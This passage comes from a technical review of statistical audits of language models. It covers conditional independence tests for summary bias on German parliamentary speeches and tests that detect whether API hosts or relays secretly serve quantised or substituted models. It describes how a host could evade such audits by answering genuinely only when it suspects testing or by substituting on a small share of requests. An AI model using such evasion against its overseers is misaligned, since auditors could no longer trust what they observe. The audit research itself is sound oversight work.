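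The new null hypothesis is also untestable without restrictions, so this test relies on accurate regressions too. It cannot detect an effect of H that leaves the average of R unchanged. For example, a model might summarise two parties' speeches equally harshly on average but much less consistently for one of them, and the projected covariance measure would treat that model as satisfying the null hypothesis. This limitation does not apply if R is binary, such as whether the model refused, because the average then determines the whole distribution. For other responses, R ⊥⊥ H | Q holds only if H adds nothing to the prediction of any increasing function of R, such as whether the harshness score exceeds 7. Lundborg and colleagues suggest searching for a revealing function of R as well as of H, but leave this to future work.

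### Conditional randomisation

Regression accuracy is hard to guarantee when R comes from a large neural network. The conditional randomisation test makes no assumption about how R depends on Q, but it requires the auditor to know the distribution of H given Q. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced the test for problems with many variables, where standard methods can fail even if their model is correct. In one of the paper's simulations, the response was a coin flip unrelated to any of 200 variables. With 500 observations, ordinary logistic regression gave a p-value below 0.05 for a given variable about 17 percent of the time. The rate was the same with 5,000 observations and 2,000 variables.

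The auditor computes any statistic T that measures association between R and H, such as the difference in average harshness between the parties. Then, for each speech, the auditor draws a simulated value of H from P(H | Q = q), without looking at the response, and recomputes T. After K rounds of this, the p-value is

(1 + number of rounds in which the simulated T is at least the real T) / (K + 1).

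If R ⊥⊥ H | Q, the response carries no information about H once Q is fixed, so the real values of H have the same distribution given Q and R as the simulated ones. The real and simulated columns of H are therefore exchangeable, and the chance that the real one ranks in the top 5 percent is at most 5 percent. This bound holds exactly for any sample size and any statistic. Zhu and colleagues applied the same ranking argument to copies of a model. The test requires no extra queries because every round reuses the same responses.

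The choice of statistic affects the test's power. An auditor could train a predictor of R from H and Q and measure how much its error grows when simulated values replace the real H. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of this kind for data that arrive one observation at a time. A test that uses only the prediction errors discards information, so in theory a test based on the full distribution of R given H and Q has more power. In practice the simpler test can have more power, because the auditor would have to estimate that distribution and would do so badly.

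For the speech audit, the auditor does not know P(H | Q) and would have to train a classifier to estimate it. Suppose the classifier misses a phrase that one party favours, and the model repeats that phrase in its summaries. The simulated party labels will then match the summaries less well than the real ones do, even if the model has added nothing, and the test will tend to reject conditional independence. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues note that the exact guarantee no longer holds whenever P(H | Q) is an estimate. They consider existing bounds on how much this weakens the guarantee too pessimistic, because these cover the worst possible statistic, and derive tighter ones.

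Benchmarks in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) suggest that the damage can still be large. On simple Gaussian data, every method controlled false positives when it was given the true conditional distribution. When the methods had to learn that distribution, several of those competing with the paper's own had severely inflated false positive rates or little power, particularly if they learned it as the data came in. Developers of one of the tested methods ran the comparison, but the results agree with He and colleagues' diagnosis.

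Auditors often want to test several attributes at once, such as party, gender, age and region. Running a separate test for each and dividing the permitted false positive rate among them can make real dependence harder to detect. In an experiment with eight variables, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Multivariate Conditional Independence Using Exchangeable Sampling and Sufficient Statistics*, found that this approach had less than 15 percent power where a classical joint test had over 60 percent. Their method simulates all the variables together. If the auditor knows the general form of P(H | Q), it also avoids estimating that distribution's unknown parameters. The auditor computes a summary of the real H values that contains all their information about the parameters, then simulates only values with the same summary. For example, if each H is an independent toss of a coin with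 unknown bias, the summary is the number of heads. Given that number, every arrangement of heads and tails is equally likely, whatever the bias, so the auditor can simulate H by shuffling the real values.

### Prompts that the auditor assigns

An auditor who writes the prompts can know this distribution exactly. Let L be a feature of the prompt that the auditor assigns at random, such as the party label above a speech, and let Q now be the rest of the prompt. If a fair coin decides each label, then P(L | Q) is one half for every speech. The conditional randomisation test of R ⊥⊥ L | Q is then exact, however the response R depends on the text, and it needs no regression or classifier.

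A small case can be worked by hand. The auditor takes eight speeches and picks four of them at random to carry the label of party 1, while the other four carry the label of party 2. Each goes to the model in a fresh conversation, and a rater who does not know the labels scores the harshness of each summary. Suppose the scores are

- party 1: 9, 8, 7 and 5, which sum to 29
- party 2: 6, 4, 3 and 2, which sum to 15.

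There are 70 ways to choose four speeches out of eight, and the auditor was equally likely to pick each of them. If the label has no effect, the eight scores would have been the same whichever four the auditor picked. Only two of the 70 choices would then have given party 1 a total of at least 29: the actual one and the one that picks the speeches scoring 9, 8, 7 and 6. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029.

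If party 1 had received the four highest scores, the p-value would have been 1/70, or 0.014. That is the smallest p-value possible with eight prompts, so an auditor who insists on a false positive rate of 1 percent can never reject, even if the label changes every summary drastically. With these scores, a test at the 5 percent level has an actual false positive rate of only 2.9 percent. It rejects only when the total is 29 or 30, because four of the choices give a total of at least 28, for a p-value of 0.057. With ten prompts of each kind there are 184,756 choices, and these limits hardly matter.

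The speeches in this test can differ in any way. Differences between them add noise, which reduces power, but they cannot bias the test because the labels were assigned at random. The same calculation would be wrong for eight speeches with their real speakers, four from each party, because the parties' own words might explain the difference in harshness, and shuffling does not account for that.

Randomising the label shows whether the model responds to a stated party, but not whether its weights carry information about the actual speaker, which was the broader question in the speech audit. The auditor also has to choose an edit that changes only the intended feature, which is easier for a printed label than for a feature such as tone.

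### Prompts that the auditor repeats

Sending the same prompt many times makes Q take only a few values, which removes the condition that the impossibility theorem depends on. For example, an auditor could send each of 50 prompts ten times to both the audited model and a reference model. If the models have the same response distribution on a given prompt, its 20 replies are exchangeable, provided each comes from a separate conversation. The auditor can shuffle the model names among the 20 replies to each prompt, then recompute an overall measure of difference. Because the names are shuffled only within each prompt, the auditor doesn't need to model how responses depend on Q. The result applies only to those 50 prompts.

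Repeated queries do not help the speech audit, because a speech has the same author each time the auditor sends it. They can even hide the effect the auditor is looking for. Suppose the auditor has the model summarise each speech 100 times and uses the average harshness as a very accurate m̂_R for that speech. If what the model learned about the speaker in training affects its summaries, it affects all 100 and therefore their average. The residuals then contain only sampling noise, which is unrelated to H, so the generalised covariance measure will not detect the effect. The regression has to estimate how harshly the model would summarise such a speech if it had learned nothing about the author in training, and the auditor can learn that only from other speeches that are similar in the relevant ways.

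## What changes when the tested variables are texts?

The tests described so far subtract, multiply and average, so they need numbers. An auditor cannot subtract one speech from another, or rely on a regression to be accurate when its input is raw text. The usual solution is to replace each text with an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the text. Most embeddings come from neural networks trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. An embedding keeps only part of what was in the text, and how much the loss matters depends on which text was embedded.

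### Why the source text matters more than the response

If R ⊥⊥ H | Q, then anything computed from R alone is also independent of H given Q. Embedding the response therefore cannot create a false positive, provided the auditor chooses the embedding without using the tested values of H, but it can hide a real dependence. If a model's bias shows in the adjectives of its summaries and the embedding barely captures adjectives, the test loses power.

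Embedding Q is riskier because the test then compares speeches that have similar embeddings but may differ in other ways. Suppose an embedding records a speech's topic but not its tone. One topic has 100 angry speeches and 100 calm ones. Party 1 gave 80 of the angry speeches and 20 of the calm ones. The model writes harsh summaries for 80 percent of the angry speeches and 20 percent of the calm ones, regardless of the speaker's party.

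| | Harsh summaries, party 1 | Harsh summaries, party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Angry speeches | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Calm speeches | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| All speeches | 68 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

Within each tone, the two parties fare equally well, so R ⊥⊥ H | Q. But the embedding gives all 200 speeches the same numbers, so the test can use only the bottom row. A standard comparison of 68 and 32 percent gives a p-value below one in a million. Tone is an omitted variable, a common cause of R and H.

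Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, derive the size of this error for tests that correlate residuals. Take the variance in R that remains after predicting R from the embedding, and let a be the share of it that the full text would explain. Let b be the same share for H, and let λ be the correlation between the two parts that the embedding misses. If R ⊥⊥ H | Q, the residuals have a correlation of

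|λ| √(ab)

in absolute value. In the example, tone explains 36 percent of the remaining variance in both harshness and party, and λ is 1, so the correlation is 0.36.

Unlike the regression errors in the previous section, this error does not shrink as the auditor collects more data. Suppose the embedding misses 1 percent on each side and λ is 1. A test at the 5 percent level then has a false positive rate of about 6 percent with 1,000 speeches and about 61 percent with 50,000. Social scientists face the same problem when they adjust for a trait they can measure only imperfectly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) reports false positive rates approaching 100 percent in some cases, with the worst rates in large samples.

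### Sufficient embeddings

Simnacher and colleagues call an embedding ψ(Q) of the text Q sufficient if, once ψ(Q) is known, the full text carries no further information about H, or if it carries none about the embedded response. Either condition is enough. For example, if ψ(Q) keeps everything in the speech that bears on the speaker's party, the rest of the speech adds nothing about party. If the summary adds nothing about party beyond the speech, it then adds nothing beyond the embedding either, so a valid test on the embeddings is also valid for the texts. The embedding that misses tone would be sufficient if tone affected the summaries but was equally common in both parties.

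The idea is older than language model audits. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) describes embeddings that keep what predicts a treatment and its outcome and discard the rest of the text. But a general-purpose embedding model isn't specifically trained to keep the information an auditor needs. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) notes that an embedding may also have too few dimensions to hold all of that information.

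Data cannot confirm that an embedding is sufficient, because sufficiency is itself a claim of conditional independence and falls under Shah and Peters's theorem. If a richer embedding predicts H better, the first one was insufficient, but if it doesn't, the first may still be insufficient because both may lack the same information about H.

An embedding can also contain too much information. If the embedding model has memorised who gave each speech, ψ(Q) may encode the speaker's party directly. The summary then adds no information about party beyond ψ(Q), so the test will miss anything the summary reveals that the speech doesn't.

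### The German parliament study

Simnacher and colleagues took their speeches from transcripts of the German parliament between September 1949 and May 2022. They prompted two models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to act as an experienced political analyst and summarise each speech concisely and objectively in three or four sentences. H was either the speaker's party group, which had seven categories, or the speaker's gender. The test sets contained about 54,000 speeches for party group and 51,000 for gender.

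Simnacher and colleagues used four general embedding models and also trained their own by fitting a German language model with 134 million parameters to predict party group or gender from speeches or summaries outside the test set. They used the last layer of this model as the embedding. They then applied the projected covariance measure to test whether the summary improved predictions of H. The measure considers only averages, which loses nothing here because H is a category.

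Before the real test, they checked the method on semi-synthetic data. They kept the real speeches and Gemma's summaries but drew an artificial H at random, with probabilities that depended only on one model's embedding of the speech. This made R ⊥⊥ H | Q true by construction, and any embedding of Q that included that model's embedding was sufficient.

When a two-valued H was generated from the Qwen embedding model (not the Qwen summariser), tests that included that embedding had false positive rates of at most 12 percent with 10,000 speeches. Each rate comes from 50 simulated datasets, so 12 percent is only slightly more than chance would usually produce if the true rate were 5 percent. When the test used the three other general embeddings instead, the false positive rate was 6 percent with 1,000 speeches, 48 percent with 5,000 and 86 percent with 10,000. Adding a learned embedding to those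 three reduced the rate with 10,000 speeches to 38 percent.

When a different embedding model, Jina, generated H, leaving out its embedding did little harm: no test of a categorical H rejected more than about 13 percent of the time. The harm from an insufficient embedding therefore depends on what information it lacks. The simulation cannot show what these embeddings lack about real party membership, which is not a simple function of any model's embedding.

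On the real data, all 16 tests rejected the null hypothesis. The table gives the test statistics, for which the threshold is again 1.645.

| Embedding of speech | Embedding of summary | Gemma, gender | Gemma, party group | Qwen, gender | Qwen, party group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | 24.7 | 34.7 | 34.1 | 51.3 |
| General and learned | General and learned | 4.2 | 11.9 | 5.5 | 18.3 |
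| General and learned | Learned | 3.5 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 17.5 |
| Learned | Learned | 4.6 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 20.0 |

### Would an insufficient embedding explain the result?

The general embeddings did not capture all the information in the speeches about who was speaking, which explains at least part of the first row. Adding the learned embeddings reduced the statistic for gender in Gemma's summaries from 24.7 to 4.2. A still better embedding might remove the rest. Simnacher and colleagues think the remaining bias is probably not large, because adding the four general embeddings to the learned embedding of the speech changed the statistics only slightly, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule it out.

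A summary could improve the prediction of party even if everything in it came from the speech. This is a concern here because the summarisers have 12 and 27 billion parameters, while the model behind the learned embeddings has 134 million. If the smaller model misses an ironic aside or an allusion to a party conference in the speech, it may still detect the point when the summary states it plainly.

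The embeddings would need to miss very little information to produce the gender result on Gemma's summaries. With all the embeddings included, that test had a statistic of 4.2 on an evaluation half of about 25,400 speeches. Dividing 4.2 by the square root of 25,400 gives a residual correlation of roughly 0.026. By Thams and Lundborg's formula, missing information that accounts for 2.6 percent of the remaining variance on each side could produce this correlation if λ were 1. The statistics for party group are about three times as large, so the embeddings would have to miss more information to explain them.

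Thams and Lundborg tested embeddings on model-written text for which the null hypothesis was exactly true. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote a reader's comment and a newsletter summary for each of 3,000 online posts in separate calls, so the two texts were independent given the post. Thams and Lundborg then scored the sentiment of both texts and tried to adjust for the post with various embeddings. The unadjusted correlation was 0.516, and two standard embeddings reduced it only to 0.215 and 0.232. Even the model's own internal activations left a correlation of about this size, and the test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis with every embedding. The embeddings may not be the only cause, since 3,000 posts may be too few to fit the regressions well.

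An auditor who doubts that an embedding is sufficient can set a tolerance (an upper limit on √(ab)) in advance and reject only if the correlation is too large for that limit to explain. If the auditor assumes that predictions from the embedding have a mean squared error at most 10 percent above that of the best predictions from the full text, the tolerance is 0.091. In an example from the paper, the observed correlation is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02, and applying this tolerance raises the p-value from below 10⁻⁸ to 0.07.

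The limit is hard to choose. In the experiment with posts, Thams and Lundborg could work out the true value of √(ab) by having the model write each text 20 more times. A tolerance of half that value gave almost as many false positives as no tolerance, and with the full value the test had power only against the strongest dependence. In the speech audit, the auditor can generate new summaries to see how a summary varies given the speech, but cannot redraw H in the same way because each speech has only one author.

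### Would memorisation or bias explain it?

Memorisation would produce a rejection even with a perfect embedding, as it did with the nearest-neighbour model, which needed no embedding. If a language model had memorised a speech in training, its summary could likewise include a phrase the model associates with the speaker's party. But the study did not measure whether either summariser had memorised any speech.

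Gemma's summary can add information "beyond the speech" only for someone who lacks the model's weights and has to infer the speaker from the speech alone. Gemma generated its summaries without randomness, so anyone with both the speech and the weights could reproduce the summary exactly.

A model may be biased in the everyday sense even if R doesn't depend on H given Q. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes summaries that leave out some groups of speakers from summaries that misrepresent their positions. A model could do both using only cues in Q. R ⊥⊥ H | Q would still hold, as it did for the model that inferred a speaker's gender from her phrasing. An insufficient embedding might miss those cues and cause the test to reject the null hypothesis anyway, but the auditor would have found a real bias by accident. Conversely, a model that recalls a speaker's party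 and adds it to an otherwise fair summary violates the null hypothesis without treating anyone unfairly.

A rejection therefore does not show whether the cause was a memorised speech or a missed cue, and neither implies unfair treatment. Simnacher and colleagues likewise say that their test does not identify the mechanism behind the extra information or measure its amount on an interpretable scale.

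The data also has two problems that can increase false positives. First, the general embedding models may have trained on the same speeches, so the extra information could come from those models instead of the summarisers. Second, the test treats every speech as an independent observation, even though the cleaned corpus of 274,598 speeches has only 4,030 identified speakers, an average of 68 speeches each.

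Testing speeches by people who left no trace in D, such as newcomers elected after the developers had collected it, could separate memorisation from the other explanations. A fixed model cannot add information about such speakers, so a rejection would have to come from the embeddings, the regressions or chance. The corpus is poorly suited to this check because it ends in May 2022, well before the release of either summariser.

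### CLEAR: comparing neighbouring responses

An auditor can avoid embedding the source text by asking a narrower question. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*, ask whether the content of a response helps to predict the feedback it receives, beyond simple recorded features such as length. Let Y be the feedback score and C the list of recorded features. The null hypothesis is

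E(Y | R, C) = E(Y | C).

Their test, CLEAR, uses half the data to fit a regression that predicts Y from C. On the other half, it computes each response's residual r. It then embeds the responses and links each to its k nearest neighbours, the responses with the most similar embeddings. If content matters, linked responses should tend to have residuals with the same sign, because similar responses beat or miss their predictions together. The statistic is

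T = −Σ rᵢrⱼ / √(Σ rᵢ²rⱼ²),

where both sums run over the linked pairs. Under the null hypothesis, the residuals of different responses are unrelated and each product averages zero. In large samples the auditor can then use the same thresholds of −1.96 and 1.96 as for the generalised covariance measure.

Take five responses, with embeddings of a single number for simplicity and k equal to 1.

| Response | Embedding | Actual score | Score predicted from length | Residual |
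|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 9 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| E | 10 | 4 | 7 | −3 |

A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, as are D and E, and C's nearest neighbour is B. The linked pairs are AB, BC and DE, and their products are 2, 2 and 6. The products sum to 10 and their squares to 44, so T = −10/√44 = −1.51, and the p-value is 0.13. If E's residual were 3 instead of −3, the last product would be −6 and T would be 0.30. With three links, the absolute value of T cannot exceed √3 ≈ 1.73, so five responses linked in this way cannot produce a rejection, however clear the pattern is.

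Using half the data only for the regression wastes information, so Liu and colleagues also give a cross-fitted version, which swaps the two halves, repeats the calculation and combines the results. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 observations and a curved relationship between the predictor and the score, cross-fitted CLEAR had 96 percent power, compared with 32 percent for the best competing method.

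CLEAR can miss an effect of content that reverses with the recorded features. Suppose raters like formal language in long replies and dislike it equally in short ones. Formal replies of different lengths may then be neighbours with opposite residuals, and the negative products of those residuals cancel the positive products from other pairs.

### Three applications

Liu and colleagues applied CLEAR to three datasets. They ran each test on 200 random splits and reported twice the median p-value. Doubling the median controls the false positive rate if each run's p-value is valid.

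The OpenAssistant data contain 3,400 replies that crowdworkers wrote and other people rated for quality. After adjusting for prompt length, reply length and the number of ratings, cross-fitted CLEAR gave a p-value of 0.002 and the projected covariance measure gave 0.077. In the Chatbot Arena data, Mistral-7B served as a judge model (a language model that scores other models' responses) and chose between two responses in each of 3,000 pairs. After adjusting for length and for which models wrote the responses, cross-fitted CLEAR found evidence that the judge's choices depended on the responses' content, with a p-value of 0.0008, while the projected covariance measure gave 0.21. These tests do not show whether the judge's choices were right.

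CLEAR detected nothing at the 5 percent level in PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions written by models and checked by people. Liu and colleagues tested whether the embeddings of 1,000 problems and their solutions helped predict whether an annotator had found an error, after adjusting for length, number of steps, subject, difficulty and the round of data collection. The cross-fitted p-value was 0.068, and without cross-fitting it was 0.29. Cross-fitted CLEAR gave a p-value below 0.05 in 117 of the 200 splits, so an auditor who used only one split would more likely than not have reported a detection.

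Whether a solution contains an error surely depends on its content, so the null hypothesis is almost certainly false here. The test probably missed this dependence because the embedding reflects general meaning. A solution with a wrong sign in one line means nearly the same as a correct solution, so the two may well be neighbours. With only 1,000 solutions, the test may also have lacked the data to detect a weak pattern.

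### What a rejection means in each test

The parliament study needs an embedding of the speech that retains everything relevant, a model that predicts H from the speech and summary together, and regressions on up to 1,888 numbers. CLEAR needs one regression, on 5 to 25 recorded features in these applications. That regression must still be accurate, because if it makes similar errors for neighbouring responses, those errors alone will make their residuals match. With a fixed k, the regression's typical error must shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of responses in the evaluation half. A larger k requires greater accuracy.

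CLEAR avoids the problem of insufficient embeddings because its null hypothesis refers only to features that the auditor has measured. For the same reason, more things can cause a rejection. In the OpenAssistant data, the embedding of a reply also reflects the subject of the prompt. If raters are stricter about medical questions than about recipes, scores will depend on the embedding even after accounting for length, although within each subject the raters may care only about length. Rejecting CLEAR's null hypothesis would then be correct, but it would not show that raters reward good answers.

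An auditor could use CLEAR for the parliament question by letting Y be the speaker's gender and C an embedding of the speech, but tone would be an omitted variable if the embedding missed it. Angry speeches would tend to have harsh summaries, so their summaries would be neighbours. If men gave more of the angry speeches, those neighbours would also tend to have residuals of the same sign, and CLEAR would reject even if the summaries revealed nothing about gender beyond what the speeches did.

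## Can comparison with known models reveal a model's identity or type?

An embedding of the source text may leave out whatever made two responses differ. An auditor who sends the same prompts to two models avoids this problem, because the prompts cannot explain a difference between the models' responses. Sending the same prompts helps when the auditor wants to know which model is behind an interface. Many companies host open models, such as Meta's Llama, and sell access to customers, who see only the responses. A host can cut costs by quantising a model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or by serving a cheaper model under the same name. It might also watermark the responses by nudging the choice of tokens so that software can later recognise the text.

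### Two samples of responses

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference model, in this case the published weights running on a trusted machine. The null hypothesis is that both have the same distribution of responses, P(R | Q = q), for every prompt q in the test.

The test measures the similarity of two responses by counting the positions at which they have the same token. For each prompt, the auditor adds the average similarity among the reference responses to the average similarity among the host's responses, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. The mean over all prompts estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero if they match.

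Suppose the reference model replies "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the host's model replies "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Each model's two replies match at two word positions, while replies from different models match at 0.5 positions on average, so the statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. The auditor then shuffles the model names among the replies. The other two ways to divide the four replies into pairs give 0 and −3. The real division therefore ranks first of three, which gives a p-value of 1/3, and four replies are far too few to reject the hypothesis that the models are the same.

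Matching tokens by position can miss a difference between models. If one model replies AA or BB and another replies AB or BA, each with equal probability, both letters are equally common at each position in both models. The MMD is then zero, although the models never give the same reply. Counting only identical replies would detect this difference, but long replies rarely repeat exactly, so a small sample would usually contain no matches.

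In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked five open models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test's median power to detect quantised and watermarked versions was 77.4 percent. Its power was much lower when the models differed only in using 32-bit or 16-bit weights. The test also detected fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the new data were code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia passages.

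Few customers would object to 16-bit weights, so the null hypothesis in an audit of commercial hosts allowed either precision. The auditor tested each host against both versions and rejected the null hypothesis only if both p-values were below 0.01. If a host serves one of the two versions, the test against that version rejects at most 1 percent of the time, so the combined test's false positive rate is also at most 1 percent. The combined test has less power than a single test because both tests must reject.

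In the summer of 2024, the audit flagged 11 of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's version of one model) across nine companies. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Together AI's passed every test even though the company had disclosed that it quantised models, so a pass did not show that the weights were unaltered. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

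The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But Perplexity's outputs appeared less varied, and a host using the published weights could produce that effect by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens.

### Ranking one response among 99

A host that sees the same prompt ten times may suspect an audit and answer with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from real conversations. The auditor needs a local copy of the reference model, and follows four steps:

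1. Send a prompt once to the host and, say, 99 times to the local copy.
2. Score all 100 responses. For each token, find its position in the reference model's ranking of possible next tokens, and take the logarithm of that position. The score is the average of these logarithms, so a high score means that the reference model found the tokens surprising.
3. Find the percentile of the host's response, which is the share of local responses with a lower score. Break ties at random.
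4. Repeat with other prompts, and test whether the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the host's response has four tokens, which the reference model ranked 1st, 1st, 3rd and 8th. The logarithms of these ranks are 0, 0, 1.10 and 2.08, so the score, which is their average, is 0.79. Of the 99 local responses, 90 score lower, three score the same and six score higher. The auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.4, and counts that fraction of the ties. The percentile is (90 + 0.4 × 3)/99 = 0.92.

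If the host serves the reference model, its response is exchangeable with the 99 local ones and is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. A genuine response would rank this high about 8 percent of the time, so one prompt proves little. To combine n prompts, the auditor sorts their percentiles from u₁ to uₙ and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − uᵢ)².

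The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th percentile would fall if all n were evenly spread. For example, four evenly spread percentiles would fall at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the observed percentiles are instead 0.55, 0.70, 0.81 and 0.92, ω² is 0.34. With many prompts, a test at the 5 percent level rejects when ω² is above about 0.46. If 40 prompts showed the same pattern, ω² would be 3.4, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference.

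The score can also fail to reveal a substitute whose replies have different content but equally surprising tokens, because the percentiles would still be evenly spread. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores and chose this one because it separated models best in their trials, but another score might work better for other models.

### Substituting another model on some requests

A host can also make detection harder by sending only a share s of requests to a cheaper model. Let G(u) be the proportion of the cheaper model's percentiles that fall below u. Across all requests, the proportion is

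(1 − s)u + sG(u),

which differs from the even spread by s(G(u) − u). The Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up squared differences, so the evidence from each prompt shrinks roughly with s². A host that substitutes on a tenth of requests therefore forces the auditor to use about 100 times as many prompts as one that always substitutes.

Zhu and colleagues ran experiments with 100 requests to the host, varying s from 0 to 1 and averaging the power over that range. Against 4-bit versions of three models, the rank test averaged between 0.39 and 0.64, and the MMD test between 0.21 and 0.63. But against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test averaged about 0.05, no better than rejecting at random. Both tests were much better at detecting hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, where the rank test averaged between 0.86 and 0.90.

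Ordinary-looking prompts make the audit harder to detect, but a host that knows the method could evade the audit without detecting it, by using the genuine model whenever it expects the cheaper one to produce unusual scores. Zhu and colleagues did not test the method against such a host.

### Wrong answers as a fingerprint

The rank test works only for models with public weights. Customers often buy closed models, such as GPT and Claude, through companies called relays, which resell access to other companies' interfaces. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for "knowledge boundary as fingerprint", compares a relay's responses with those from the developer's official interface.

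An audit can compare two endpoints using moderately obscure questions, to which one model reliably repeats an answer that other models often do not give. Most models agree on well-known facts, and a model may answer a very obscure question differently each time. The repeated answer need not be correct, because the audit only checks whether the endpoints agree. For example, GPT-5.4's stored answer for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane is 126 °C. When Fang and colleagues tested questions like this on four models, each model repeated its own stored answers 84 to 93 percent of the time, while the other models matched them 44 to 79 percent of the time.

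The auditor has the reference model propose questions with numerical answers, and keeps the ones the model answers consistently when the wording or temperature changes. A small, cheap model can help remove questions that are too easy. The auditor then asks the reference model the remaining questions again, to measure how often its new answers differ from the stored ones, and finally asks the relay the same questions.

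For GPT-5.4, 317 questions remained, and the model answered five of them (1.6 percent) inconsistently. The 99 percent upper confidence bound on its true rate of inconsistent answers is 4.1 percent. The null hypothesis is that the relay's disagreement rate is no higher than this bound, so a test at the 5 percent level rejects it if the relay gives 20 or more answers that differ from the model's. A relay that serves the genuine model would give about five. This calculation treats the answers as independent, but the auditor sends the questions in batches of ten, so one faulty batch could cause several disagreements.

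Fang and colleagues tried the test on every pairing of 16 commercial models. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials where both endpoints served the same model, or in 28 more such trials in September 2026 that included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. If those 44 trials were independent, the false positive rate could be as high as 6.6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

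The test missed 13 of the 85 substitutions in which the replacement was in a more expensive tier. In ten of those misses, the claimed model was GPT-4.1-nano. A stronger model can produce many of the facts that a weaker one can, so their answers often match. Relays have little financial reason to substitute a more expensive model, but the misses still matter to an auditor who only wants to identify the model.

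Fang and colleagues tested partial substitution by replaying stored responses, assuming that the relay chose at random which batches to divert. After two rounds of questions, a version of the test designed for this case had 95 percent power when the relay diverted between 15 and 34 percent of requests to a budget model. For the test to reach the same power when the substitute was of the same class as the claimed model, the relay had to divert between 22 and 55 percent.

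On six real relay platforms, the original test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. If all the relays had been honest, a test at the 5 percent level would have flagged at most one or two on average. On one platform, 47.9 percent of the answers from "Claude Opus 4.6" differed from the stored ones, compared with 4.3 percent on the official interface. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

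### What does a rejection show?

The pricing pattern makes substitution a plausible explanation, but a rejection shows only that the responses differ by more than the null hypothesis allows. In one audit by Zhu and colleagues, the MMD test rejected every time because the host's software dropped the space at the start of each response. Restoring the space reduced the rejection rate to 21 percent. The rank test rejected 19 percent of the time without this correction. Running the same model on a different graphics processor also raised rejection rates above the nominal 5 percent, to between 8 and 14 percent for the MMD test and between 6 and 9 percent for the rank test.

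A system prompt, the instructions a provider places before the user's text, can also cause a rejection. Fang and colleagues varied the system prompt, temperature and supporting documents on five models. The MMD test rejected in 29 of 30 trials in which the underlying model was unchanged, while KBF rejected in none. Both tests detected all 60 substitutions under the same conditions.

Fang and colleagues count the 29 rejections as false positives. But they may well be correct under Gao and colleagues' null hypothesis, because a new system prompt or temperature changes P(R | Q = q). An auditor who concludes from them that the weights differ would be making a false accusation. A customer who paid for a model with no hidden instructions might still want to know about these changes.

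Such a customer can't rely on KBF to detect quantisation. It flagged none of nine quantised endpoints, although a more sensitive question-by-question comparison distinguished four of them from the reference. KBF can also wrongly flag the right model. When instructed to give approximate answers, Kimi-K2 disagreed with its stored answers 20 percent of the time, and KBF flagged it.

The auditor therefore has to decide before testing which changes still count as the same model. Gao and colleagues allow two precisions, and an auditor can extend their method to a longer list of acceptable versions, rejecting the endpoint only if it fails against every one. Each added version makes real substitutions harder to detect, and the list cannot cover a change the auditor did not anticipate, such as a missing space.

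### Placing models on a map

A mismatch with one reference model may have nothing to do with H, so an auditor can instead compare the audited model with two groups of models, one labelled as having H and one as lacking it, and see which group it resembles. Gao and colleagues did part of this by measuring the MMD between 13 models. Models from the same family were usually closer to one another than models of the same size, which suggests that training data mattered more than size.

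Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, turn such distances into a classifier. The auditor sends m prompts to every model and embeds the responses. For models i and j and prompt q, let X and X′ be the embeddings of two independent responses from model i, and Y and Y′ those from model j. The squared energy distance between the two response distributions is

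e_q(i, j) = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where ‖X − Y‖ is the distance between two embeddings. The formula has the same structure as Gao and colleagues' statistic, with distances in place of similarities and the signs reversed. If the models generate text without randomness, the last two terms are zero, so only the distance between the two responses remains. The squared distance between the models, d(i, j)², is the average of e_q(i, j) over the m prompts.

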